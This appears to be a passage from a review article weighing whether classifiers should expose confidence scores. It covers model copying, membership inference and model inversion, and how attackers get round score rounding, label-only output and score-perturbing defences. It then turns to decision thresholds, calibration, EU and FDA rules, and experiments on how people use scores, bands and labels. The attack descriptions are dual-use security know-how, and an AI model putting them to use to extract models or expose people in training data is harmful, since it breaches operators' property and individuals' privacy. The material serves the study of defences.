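The attacker lost between half a percentage point and five points when scores were rounded to one decimal. Hiding the scores led to a loss of about 18 points on the bird species but less than two on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and where the label alone provides most of the information the attacker needs.

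The best label-only copies came from an attacker who queried several altered versions of each image and averaged the returned labels to approximate the hidden scores. On CIFAR-100, a copy trained on plain labels reached 55.54% accuracy. Averaging raised this to 61.19%, which recovered more than half of the accuracy the attacker lost when the scores were hidden.

Hiding scores was a bigger obstacle to an attacker with few images. When the attacker started with 1,000 images and generated variations of them, the best copy of the Caltech256 model reached 63.16% with full scores, 54.78% with scores given to one decimal place and 32.02% with labels alone. A company whose data is unlike anything in public collections may therefore gain more from hiding scores than these benchmarks suggest, at least until someone collects similar data.

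### Altered scores against copying

Some operators would rather return misleading scores than none. MAD, one of the defences Tang and colleagues tested, keeps the label unchanged but alters the scores to misdirect the copy's training as much as possible. Against an attacker who trusted the scores, it reduced the copy's result on Caltech256 from 83.00% to 66.20%, well below the result when only labels were returned.

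The advantage disappeared once the attacker knew about the defence. An attacker can apply the same alteration to scores from their own models, train a second network to reverse it, and use that network to clean the target's answers. This brought the copy back to 80.16%. Another attack builds a table of possible true scores and their altered versions, then averages the true scores that could have produced a given answer. It reached 82.80%, almost as good as with no defence. That figure is closer to a worst case, because Tang and colleagues drew the table's entries from near the true scores, which a real attacker wouldn't know. Simple random noise is no better if the attacker can repeat each query and average out the noise.

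The defence ModelGuard-S groups similar score lists. For each label, the service keeps a sequence of representative lists. It answers a query with the first representative that is close enough to the true scores, and if there is none, it adds the true list to the end of the sequence. Many different predictions get the same answer, so an attacker can't tell which true scores produced it. Because the service uses the first match and adds new lists only at the end, repeating a query always returns the same answer. If it picked the nearest representative instead, a newly added one could change the answer and reveal that the input lies near the edge of a group.

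With this defence, the best copies reached 75.17% on Caltech256 and 55.56% on CUB200, close to the results for bare labels. In these tests the defence could change any one score by up to 0.5, so a user might see 0.45 where the model had calculated 0.95. The altered scores still had some use. Tang and colleagues used the top score to separate familiar images from images unlike anything in the training data. Bare labels give 0.5 on this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ModelGuard-S kept the result at 0.7 or above in most cases, even when it was allowed to change the scores more than in the copying tests.

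### Membership inference

A classifier that has overfitted, or partly memorised its training data, tends to be more confident about records it was trained on than about new ones. It might give a diagnosis 0.99 confidence for a patient in the training data and 0.80 for a similar patient who wasn't. If the model was trained on people with a particular disease, learning that someone is in the data reveals that they have the disease.

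*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual score-based membership inference attack. The attacker trains a "shadow" classifier on similar data and records its scores for examples it trained on and examples it didn't. A second classifier learns to tell the two groups of scores apart. The attacker then needs only one query to get the target classifier's scores for the person in question.

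MemGuard turns the score list into an adversarial example against the attacker's membership classifier. The operator trains its own membership classifier and looks for a small change to the scores that makes this classifier do no better than guessing. The change must not alter the predicted label, and the scores must still sum to one. The service then applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a chosen budget. Jia and colleagues report that attacks become less accurate as the budget grows, and that the defence also works against attack classifiers the operator has never seen.

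Since MemGuard never changes a label, it has no effect on a test that uses only labels. The crudest one guesses that a record was in the training data if the classifier gets it right. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

where $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ are the classifier's accuracy on training data and new data. If these are 100% and 80%, the guess is right 60% of the time. It takes one query, and no rounding or hiding of scores can prevent it.

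A better test measures how robust the label is. The attacker adds noise to the record, or moves it towards the decision boundary, until the label changes. Records from the training data usually need larger changes, so the attacker can use the distance to the boundary in place of the hidden confidence score. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found this at least as accurate as the standard attack on full scores. A version that needs fewer queries checks whether the label stays the same after ordinary alterations of the image. It beat the crude guess but did not match the score-based attack. Combining the two methods was more accurate than either alone, and more accurate than the score-based attack.

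Confidence bands don't prevent this kind of test either, because the attacker can measure how much noise it takes to leave the band.

Matching the score-based attack on average is a fairly weak standard. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only tests usually need many queries and do poorly when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people are in the training data, and a test is right 60% of the time for members and non-members alike. It flags 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so an accusation based on it would nearly always be wrong. Reliably exposing a named individual is much harder, with or without scores.

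### Model inversion

To reconstruct a face from a face-recognition model, the attacker can look for the image that the model scores highest for one person:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i$ is the score for person $i$. The resulting image shows features typical of that person's training photographs, though it isn't necessarily a copy of any of them. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart demonstrated this in 2015 on a softmax model of 40 people. They started with a blank image and improved it step by step using estimated gradients.

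They also tried rounding the scores. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 made the reconstructed face unrecognisable, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 left the image blank. They concluded that rounding was a simple and effective defence. Much of this result is probably due to the attack starting from a blank image. With 40 people, a blank image gets an average score of 0.025 per person, which rounds to zero at a step of 0.1, and the small probes used to estimate a gradient won't change that. They did not report an attack with larger probes or averaged answers, so the experiment shows only that rounding stops an attacker who doesn't adapt to it.

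Copying the model first can reduce the number of queries that inversion needs. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the query-based attack on the same model takes about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 for all 40 people. They used 41,216 queries to make a close copy, then reconstructed every face from the copy without querying the service again.

Attackers have since learned to work without scores. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) estimate how far records lie from the boundary between labels and convert that distance into substitute scores. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) reports results comparable with the best white-box attacks of the time and far better than those of an older attack that used the scores. An attacker who can see scores can always ignore them, so the second comparison mainly shows that the older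 attack was weak.

Later methods rely mainly on models that the attacker controls. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) uses the target's labels to train substitute models, then inverts those with white-box methods. It reports beating the previous best label-only attack by more than 15% on every benchmark. In *Unstoppable Attack* (2023), the attacker uses the target to label a public dataset, then trains a diffusion model on it to generate images for a given label. The trained model can produce an image for any of the target's classes without further optimisation.

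Another form of inversion infers one missing attribute of a person's record. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) considers an attacker who knows the rest of the record and its correct label. The attacker submits the record once for each possible value of the missing attribute. If only one value makes the model return the correct label, that value is probably the true one. The attacker then trains a second model on these cases to guess the attribute in the remaining records. Hiding the scores makes the attacker less certain but adds no queries at this stage, because a yes-or-no attribute takes two queries per record either way.

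### What hiding the scores adds to each attacker's bill

Hiding scores means an attacker needs more queries to copy a model, but the attacker pays for them only once. At Google's lowest 2016 price, 50 cents per thousand queries, copying an average softmax model from the tests by Tramèr and colleagues would cost 13 cents with scores and 13 dollars with only labels. Thirteen dollars would not deter someone from copying a valuable model, but a limit of 1,000 queries per customer would stop the label-only attack, though not the attack that uses scores. For large networks, hiding scores makes the copy less accurate, and the attacker can recover part of the lost accuracy with more queries.

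In membership inference, the attacker has to repeat the test for each person. A score-based test takes one query per record, while measuring the distance to the boundary could take hundreds, judging by the boundary attacks on images. That is manageable for an attacker interested in one patient but burdensome for one screening a hundred thousand. Both can still use the crude one-query guess.

Hiding scores probably hinders inversion less than it hinders copying or membership inference, because newer inversion attacks learn most of what a face looks like from public data and generative models, and use the target model only to match faces to identities. Once attackers have trained a substitute or a generator, they can use it for every class. No published comparison in this group changes only the scores, so the effect of hiding them can't be reliably quantified. An operator worried about inversion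 or membership inference has more to gain from reducing what the model memorises, through methods such as regularisation or training with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. These methods can reduce accuracy, but unlike hiding scores, they also change what the labels reveal.

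## What decision-makers lose when confidence is withheld

Hiding or coarsening confidence scores makes many attacks harder, but it also takes information away from people who act on the classifier's output. In 2017 Guo and colleagues argued that a classifier in a decision-making system should be accurate and also indicate when it is likely to be wrong. In their examples, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network has low confidence about whether something is in the road, and a diagnostic program should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low.

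Chen and colleagues argued that real classifiers have to output confidence scores to indicate when they may be wrong, so attackers don't need to resort to label-only attacks. Researchers still assume that classifiers must do this. In 2026, Javeri and colleagues described score-based attacks as a serious risk to deployed classifiers "that must return confidence scores".

### Who has to see the score

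Guo and colleagues give reasons why whoever makes the decision needs the confidence score, but these don't establish what Chen and colleagues' conclusion requires, that everyone who can query the classifier receives it. In a car, the score goes from the network to the braking software, and nobody outside the car has to see it. In a hospital, a program can compare the score with a cut-off and forward the case to a doctor without showing the number to whoever uploaded the scan. A bank can use a fraud score to decide on a payment while the cardholder learns only whether the payment went through.

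Guo and colleagues were also making a recommendation, which is poor evidence of what services return. Some services, such as Google Photos, have left out the confidence scores.

The conclusion is more convincing for a public prediction service, where the customer is the decision-maker and an attacker can sign up as a customer. Chen and colleagues have this setting in mind, since they ask how to serve users while stopping attackers who see the same output. An operator could give the two groups different outputs if it could tell them apart. Otherwise, it has to work out how much of the score customers need for their decisions.

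### The threshold at which a decision changes

A user with two options, such as blocking a payment or letting it through, only needs to know whether the probability of fraud is above or below one value. Let $p$ be that probability, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the payment costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, and letting it through costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when

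$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the decision threshold:

$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version that also covers the costs and benefits of correct decisions. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, so the user should block a payment that is 15% likely to be fraudulent. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5.

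The table covers 1,000 cases with calibrated scores. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9. The score bands are divided at 0.1 and 0.5.

| Cases | Probability | Cost with full scores | Cost with a label cut at 0.5 | Cost with three bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.02 | 126 (14 misses) | 126 (14 misses) | 126 (14 misses) |
| 200 | 0.2 | 160 (160 false alarms) | 360 (40 misses) | 160 (160 false alarms) |
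| 100 | 0.8 | 20 (20 false alarms) | 20 (20 false alarms) | 20 (20 false alarms) |
| Total | | 306 | 506 | 306 |

A user who sees only the label can't avoid the extra loss. The 900 cases with a negative label include 54 real ones, or 6%, which is below the user's threshold of 0.1, so acting on none of them is still the best choice. The whole difference of 200 comes from the cases scored 0.2, which lie between the user's threshold and the label's cutoff. The average loss for each of these cases is 0.8 if the user acts on it and 1.8 if not.

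If a false alarm and a miss each carry a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.5 and seeing only the label makes no difference. Both users act on the same 100 cases, and each has a total loss of 74. In this example, the label is also sufficient at any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, because no cases have scores strictly between that threshold and the label's cutoff.

The operator could instead set the label's threshold at 0.1. The first user's cost would then be 306 using only the label. But a user with equal costs would be worse off, since only 40% of the 300 cases labelled positive would be real. This user's best choice would be never to act, at a cost of 134 instead of 74.

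### Choosing the edges of the bands

The three bands work for both of these users. When a user's threshold falls on the edge of a band, every case inside that band calls for the same action, so the user loses nothing by seeing the band instead of the exact score.

The example favours bands because each one contains only a single score. Suppose instead that half of the 200 medium cases have a probability of 0.12 and half have 0.28. The user with a threshold of 0.1 acts on all of them and still has a total loss of 306. A user who assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 4 to a miss has a threshold of 0.2. With full scores, this user acts on the cases at 0.28 but not on those at 0.12, for a total loss of 196. With bands, the user can't separate them, and the loss rises to 236. Adding a band edge at 0.2 would remove this increase, but the operator has to know that the user needs it, and every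 extra edge gives an attacker another boundary to detect.

Operators often don't know their users' costs. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, study a provider in this position. Their informativeness gap is the largest average advantage that one set of forecasts could give any user over another set, with the costs on a fixed scale. When all the forecasts are calibrated and have the same average, it equals

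$$2 \max_{t} \bigl( S_1(t) - S_2(t) \bigr), \qquad S(t) = \int_0^t F(u)\, du$$

where $F(u)$ is the share of cases with a score of at most $u$. In the original example, the difference between full scores and the label peaks at 0.028, when $t$ is 0.06, so the gap is 0.056 per case. This applies to a user whose two costs add up to 2. If they add up to 10, as in the table, the loss is 280 per 1,000 cases. The user who loses most has a threshold equal to the average risk among cases with a negative label. For this user, acting on all of those cases costs exactly as much as ignoring them all.

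Some users have a different threshold for every case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth \$20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it \$20. Approving a payment of $x$ dollars earns 2% of $x$ if it is legitimate and loses all of $x$ if it is not. The bank should refuse when

$$p \ge \frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}$$

The threshold is 0.40 for a payment of \$10, 0.15 for \$100 and 0.04 for \$1,000, so no short list of bands would fit all of these thresholds.

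The bank could send its threshold with each query and receive only "above" or "below" in reply. That answer would be all the bank needs, but if the service let any customer do the same, an attacker could resubmit one image with different thresholds. Halving the range of possible scores seven times would locate the image's score to within 0.01.

### Why coarser scores can't help an ideal user

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), David Blackwell defined one source of information as more informative than another if, for every possible decision, it allows at least the same range of average outcomes. He proved that this holds whenever someone with the first source's output can imitate the second's without knowing the correct answer. A user with an exact score can do this by rounding it, converting it to a band or adding random noise, and can then act as a user of the coarser output would. The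 exact score therefore can't leave an ideal user worse off.

The cost example shows why. At probability $p$, the lowest average cost the user can achieve is

$$L(p) = \min \bigl\{ p\,C_{FN},\; (1-p)\,C_{FP} \bigr\}$$

With costs of 1 and 9, $L$ is 0.18 for a case at 0.02 and 0.8 for a case at 0.2, which averages 0.318 over the 700 and 200 cases. A user who sees only the negative label has to treat all 900 as having a probability of 0.06, and $L(0.06)$ is 0.54. The difference is 0.222 per case, which over 900 cases gives the 200 in extra cost to the user. Since $L$ rises in a straight line to the threshold and then falls in a straight line, pooling cases can raise the average cost or leave it unchanged but can't lower it.

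Blackwell's result doesn't rank every pair of outputs. A label cut at 0.1 and a label cut at 0.5 each suited one of the two users above, and neither can be computed from the other. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the same point about medical classification, where which of two sources is more useful can depend on the level of risk at which a doctor would intervene. To choose the best coarse output, an operator has to know which decisions it is for.

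The result assumes a user who knows the costs, knows what each score means and calculates without error. Only experiments can show how close people come to that.

### Referral, queues and combined evidence

Many users have more than two options. Suppose that a human reviewer can settle any case correctly at a cost of $r$. Referring a case is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{r}{C_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{C_{FP}}$$

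With $r = 0.5$ and the same costs as before, the user should refer cases with probabilities between 0.056 and 0.5, which are the 200 cases at 0.2. This reduces the total cost from 306 to 246. A user with only labels can't pick out those 200. Accepting a negative label without review costs 0.54 on average and reviewing the case costs 0.5, so this user does best by referring all 900, for a total cost of 470. Compared with a user who sees the scores, this user sends reviewers four and a half times as many cases and has almost twice the total cost.

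Referring cases for review can also hinder attackers. A fraudster whose payment has a fraud probability of 0.8 would normally have to lower it below 0.5. If the bank reviews payments with probabilities down to 0.056, the fraudster has to lower it about three times as far, measured in logits. The bank needs the score to do this but can keep it hidden from the fraudster.

This protection fails if the attacker can make the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) describes medical and autonomous systems in which a low confidence score could override the network's decision, but advises against using the raw score for this.

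Their alternative is to alter the parts of the image that contributed most to the answer and count how often the label stays the same. In one example, a sticker made a network classify a picture of a yawl, a sailing boat, as a banana. Masking the most influential pixels often restored the correct label. An operator can run this check internally to decide which cases to refer, whatever the service returns to customers.

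A bare label also makes it difficult to rank a queue. Suppose 134 of the 1,000 cases are real and inspectors have time for 300. With scores, they would take the 100 cases at 0.8 and the 200 at 0.2, and find 120 real ones. With only labels, they would take the 100 positive cases and choose 200 of the others at random, and find 92 on average.

Scores don't have to be calibrated to rank cases, because only their order matters. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which treat an input's features as independent. Their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but they tend to rank cases correctly.

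An attacker using random search also needs only the order of the scores. Rounding hinders the attacker more than the inspectors, because the attacker compares nearly identical images while inspectors compare unrelated cases. With one decimal place, the scores of the three groups in the example become 0.0, 0.2 and 0.8 and stay in the right order, but many of the small differences that guide an attacker disappear. Rounding gives only partial protection, because attackers can respond by making larger changes or averaging several answers.

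Users who combine several sources of evidence need more than the order. Suppose that a car's camera network gives the probability $p$ of an obstacle, and the radar then returns a signal that is $R$ times as likely with an obstacle as without one. If the two sensors make independent errors, the combined probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = R \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $R = 10$, a camera score of 0.2 becomes 0.71 and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.17. If the car brakes at 0.5, it should brake in the first case but not in the second. If the camera returned only "no obstacle", the software would have to start from the average of 0.06. It would get 0.39 both times and would not brake in either case. The label loses information even though its cut matches the car's threshold, because the radar signal changes which camera scores should lead to braking. Guo and colleagues also mention speech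 recognition, where a program can combine a network's probabilities with a language model's estimate of which word sequences are likely.

A user can apply the same formula when a condition is rarer or more common than in the training data. Elkan derived an equivalent correction, which assumes that positive cases look the same in both populations and that negative cases do too. If a disease affected 10% of the patients in the training data but affects only 1% of a clinic's patients, $R$ is 1/11. A score of 0.8 then falls to 0.27, but a doctor who received only the label "positive" could not make this correction.

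### When the scores are wrong

These examples all assume calibrated scores. Miscalibrated scores can lead to worse decisions than labels alone. Suppose that the 200 cases the classifier scores at 0.2 really have a probability of 0.05. A user with a threshold of 0.1 who trusts the score acts on all 200 and causes 190 false alarms, for a loss of 190. A user who sees only the label does not act on them and misses 10 real cases, for a loss of 90. The total loss is 336 with scores and 236 with labels.

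This doesn't contradict Blackwell's result, because a user who knew that 0.2 meant 0.05 would also have left the cases alone. Elkan suggests that users of a classifier with distorted probabilities find by experiment which reported score corresponds to their true threshold. That requires records of past scores and outcomes, which a new customer may not have.

Operators are usually better placed to correct the scores. Guo and colleagues measured calibration errors of 5.48% and 6.28% on two ImageNet networks, and temperature scaling reduced both to below 2%. On a benchmark of house numbers, the error was only 0.44% before correction. The networks date from 2017 or earlier, but Dashtbani and colleagues measured a low error in 2026, which suggests that newer networks aren't necessarily poorly calibrated either.

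Such averages don't guarantee that a particular user can rely on the scores. They measure confidence in the winning class, but a user with a threshold of 0.1 needs to know that the small probabilities given to losing classes are accurate. An operator who knows the users' thresholds should check calibration near those values.

Reporting scores in bands can make them more trustworthy. In histogram binning, the operator sorts past cases into bands by score and replaces each score with the share of cases in its band that were positive. Guo and colleagues found that this cut the calibration error of their 110-layer CIFAR-100 network to 2.66%, about a sixth of its original value, although temperature scaling did better. On an older and smaller network, binning raised the error from 4.85% to 6.48%. Binning can also change the predicted label when there are many classes. Still, an operator who reports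 "medium: 20% of past cases in this band were fraudulent" may serve users better than one who returns an uncorrected score to four decimals, and gives an attacker less information.

A forecast can be well calibrated and still be useless. Feng and colleagues imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. A program that always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but helps no one. A second program forecasts 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the rest, it forecasts 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. The second program is slightly miscalibrated but at least as good as the first for every decision.

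Poor calibration is therefore mainly a reason to correct scores, but it justifies withholding them when the operator can't correct them and users are likely to take them at face value.

### What regulators require

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act places a general duty on providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and robustness, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page.

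This general duty doesn't mention confidence scores. A provider might meet it with a label and clear information about how often the label is wrong, although that would be harder to defend if deployers had to refer uncertain cases or treat some errors as worse than others. Because the duty is owed to deployers, it doesn't imply that everyone who queries a classifier must receive its scores.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but Congress has exempted some programs that support clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The 2022 version gave developers a reason to leave scores out. Under that version, software that produced a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease did not meet one of the exemption criteria, so the agency would regulate it as a medical device. The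 agency deleted that statement in January 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

The deletion doesn't exempt every program that returns a risk score, since software still has to meet all the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency kept many of its existing policies. Hooper Lundy's *FDA's New Digital Health Guidance Signal Shift for Wellness Devices and CDS* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding.

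Another criterion is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, as MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide* explains. A confidence score alone is unlikely to satisfy it, because a doctor who reads that a program is 80% confident of pneumonia still doesn't know which findings led to that answer.

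## How people decide with numbers, bands and bare labels

Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal user decides at least as well with an exact score as with a coarser one. Real users misread probabilities, ignore them or give them too much weight, so coarsening the score might harm their decisions less than it would harm an ideal user's, or even improve them. Experiments measure reliance, which is how often people go along with the machine's answer, and the accuracy of their final decisions. A display can increase reliance without making decisions more accurate.

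### More reliance, same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, workers read eight facts, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose between their own prediction and a model's. Half of the workers also saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of 10 it was right about similar people. Workers earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

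Workers who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often, mainly when the model was more than 80% confident. Workers who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. The same pattern appeared when workers had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

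The workers' own predictions were right 65% of the time, and the model's were right 75% of the time. The workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so they gained nothing by relying on their own judgement when the model's confidence was low. When the model was very confident, they rarely disagreed with it, so trusting it more changed few answers.

Confidence scores are more likely to improve decisions when users have a better alternative, such as a further test or a specialist. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by training a version of the model that ignored marital status, which the workers could see. This made little difference, perhaps because the reduced model was almost as accurate as the full one. The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement because each of the eight groups had only nine workers.

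### When a yes-or-no answer beat the exact score

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) compared exact scores with coarse ones. They asked 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or refuse simplified versions of real loan applications, and paid a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. One group had no AI assistance, and another saw the AI's score for each applicant as a probability. Three more groups learned only whether the score was above a threshold, set at 30% for one group, 50% for another and 70% for the third.

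The group with the 50% threshold made the most accurate decisions, 4 percentage points above the group with exact scores and 6 points above the group without AI. It also decided about 7% faster than the group with exact scores. Its specialists closed 40% of the accuracy gap between the exact-score group and an ideal user, but were still about 6 points short of the ideal.

The 50% threshold did best because correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus, which made 0.5 the right cutoff for the decision. With two possible outcomes, "above 50%" is equivalent to a bare label. The specialists therefore did better with the output that gives an attacker the least information than with the most informative one.

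A coarse answer can help people who give the AI too little weight. Suppose a loan officer averages their own estimate of the chance of repayment with the AI's and approves the loan if the result is above 0.5. When the officer learns only that the AI's estimate is above 0.5, they treat it as 0.75. In the experiment, the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so the best decision was to follow the AI. Both invented applications below deserve approval.

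| AI's score | Officer's own estimate | Average with the exact score | Average with "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.475, refuse | 0.575, approve |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55, approve | 0.475, refuse |

The coarse answer corrects the first decision but makes the second one wrong, because it makes a weak recommendation look stronger and a strong one look weaker. It improves overall accuracy only if more cases are like the first than the second.

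The specialists also differed in how much they relied on the AI. Men and women were about equally accurate without it, but men's accuracy improved nearly four times as much with it, which Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute to men being more willing to use its advice. They predict from a statistical model that giving each specialist the threshold that suited them would add another 2.5 points of accuracy. When given a choice, more than half of the specialists preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the exact score.

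### When people know something the AI does not

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, got a different result with online participants who judged whether statements were true or false. When people made every decision, they were most accurate if they saw the AI's exact probability. A three-level "stoplight" version did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants without AI assistance were significantly less accurate.

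The participants relied on the AI too little. When it was nearly certain, they would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the advantage of exact probabilities with a function $V(x)$, the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated probability $x$ that it is true. Suppose that a service merges two equally common groups of statements, with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, and reports their average for both. Merging can't improve accuracy if

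$$V\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{V(x_1) + V(x_2)}{2}$$

This holds for every pair when $V$ is convex (curves upwards), as it was in their data. The loss is small where the curve is nearly straight, which may be why three levels were almost enough.

The two studies' results probably differ because their participants knew different things. The loan specialists had no information beyond the AI's, so a firm recommendation kept them from overruling it. The fact-checkers had some knowledge of their own, and they needed to know how strong the AI's answer was to combine the two. The stoplight result is evidence only about coarse numbers, because participants saw each of the three levels as a probability instead of a word or colour.

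The fact-checkers did better still when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and left only the uncertain ones to them. Showing them the AI's probability for those uncertain cases added almost nothing. An operator that can automate its confident decisions could therefore keep the scores inside its own software and not show them to human reviewers. This would not suit settings where a person has to make the final decision.

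### Words and percentages in chatbots

The largest recent study comparing confidence levels given in words with those given as percentages used chatbot answers, which are harder to score than a classifier's labels. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw "high" or "low" confidence below the answer, and others saw 85% or 30%. The remaining groups saw the same levels in a speech bubble, icons for the chatbot's sources, icons with a sentence expressing confidence, or no indicator.

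Participants trusted the chatbot slightly more when its confidence was shown as a high or low label than as a percentage, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Their ratings of the answer's accuracy did not differ significantly between any two kinds of indicator. The level of confidence had a small effect on these ratings, which averaged 3.77 out of 5 after a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 after a low one. Even participants who saw a low-confidence indicator tended to think the answer was accurate. The differences in trust between kinds of indicator disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

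These ratings measure what people thought of the chatbot. Nobody had to act on an answer, so the experiment can't show whether words or percentages lead to better decisions.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. A classifier's score has a clearer meaning, but a service still has to explain it, because a customer who thinks 85% means the result has already been checked may not check it themselves.

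More detail can also increase reliance without helping people find mistakes. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants made decisions with a language model that displayed its uncertainty for single tokens (words or parts of words), for relations stated in the answer, or for the whole answer. Token-level uncertainty made participants agree with the model more often but did not help them detect its errors. With relation-level uncertainty, they clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. The displays differ in which part of the answer they rate, so the results don't show how many confidence levels a classifier should report.

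People's reactions to a confident answer also depend on its content. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment with five levels of confidence, from "indecisive" to "very confident". Participants judged ten statements with help from an AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. As the title indicates, they wrongly rejected confident verdicts that someone was lying. A service can't assume that stronger wording will always make people more likely to accept its answer.

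### Bands in radiology

Medical systems often report bands, but nobody seems to have tested whether radiologists make better decisions with a band or with the exact score behind it. Most studies compare reading with and without AI, or different ways of presenting the AI's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, for example, radiology residents read mammograms without AI, then reassessed them with an AI rating of no findings or low, medium or high suspicion. They could see their earlier answers during the reassessment.

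*Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) studied a breast-ultrasound program that converts a score from 0 to 1 into four categories, "benign", "probably benign", "suspicious" and "malignant", with cutoffs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each category corresponds to a clinical course of action. Three radiologists read 500 cases in which the lesion had already been established as benign or malignant. They gave an opinion before seeing the program's output and revised it afterwards. At least four weeks later, they reread 450 of the cases with the output visible from the start.

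The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for each radiologist. The AUC is the chance that the radiologist rates a randomly chosen malignant lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Radiologist | Without AI | AI shown after a first opinion | AI shown from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
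| 3 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Only the improvements in the last column were statistically significant. The radiologists also agreed with one another more when they saw the output from the start, which suggests that they relied on it more. None of them matched the program's AUC of 0.86. In the earlier session, every radiologist saw the output after giving a first opinion, so the order of the two sessions may have affected the comparison. Some of the study's authors worked for Koios Medical, which develops the program.

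Barinov and colleagues also randomly shifted the outline around each lesion by up to 20% to see how easily cases changed category. At the boundary between "probably benign" and "suspicious", which they call the most important one for treatment, 2.7% of cases changed category in one direction and 3.3% in the other. A doctor who sees only the category can't tell which cases are this close to the boundary.

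The display doctors prefer may not be the one that leads to the best decisions. *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) found that the interface affected how well radiologists detected lung nodules and masses on chest X-rays, and that the radiologists' preferences did not match their performance.

Replacing a medical score with categories may lose little information in some cases. *Diagnostic performance of AI-powered prostate MRI against biopsy ground truth* compares a nearly continuous AI score with the same program's standard risk categories. The score was slightly better at identifying clinically significant cancer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study tested the program alone, without doctors, and a larger study might still find an advantage for the score.

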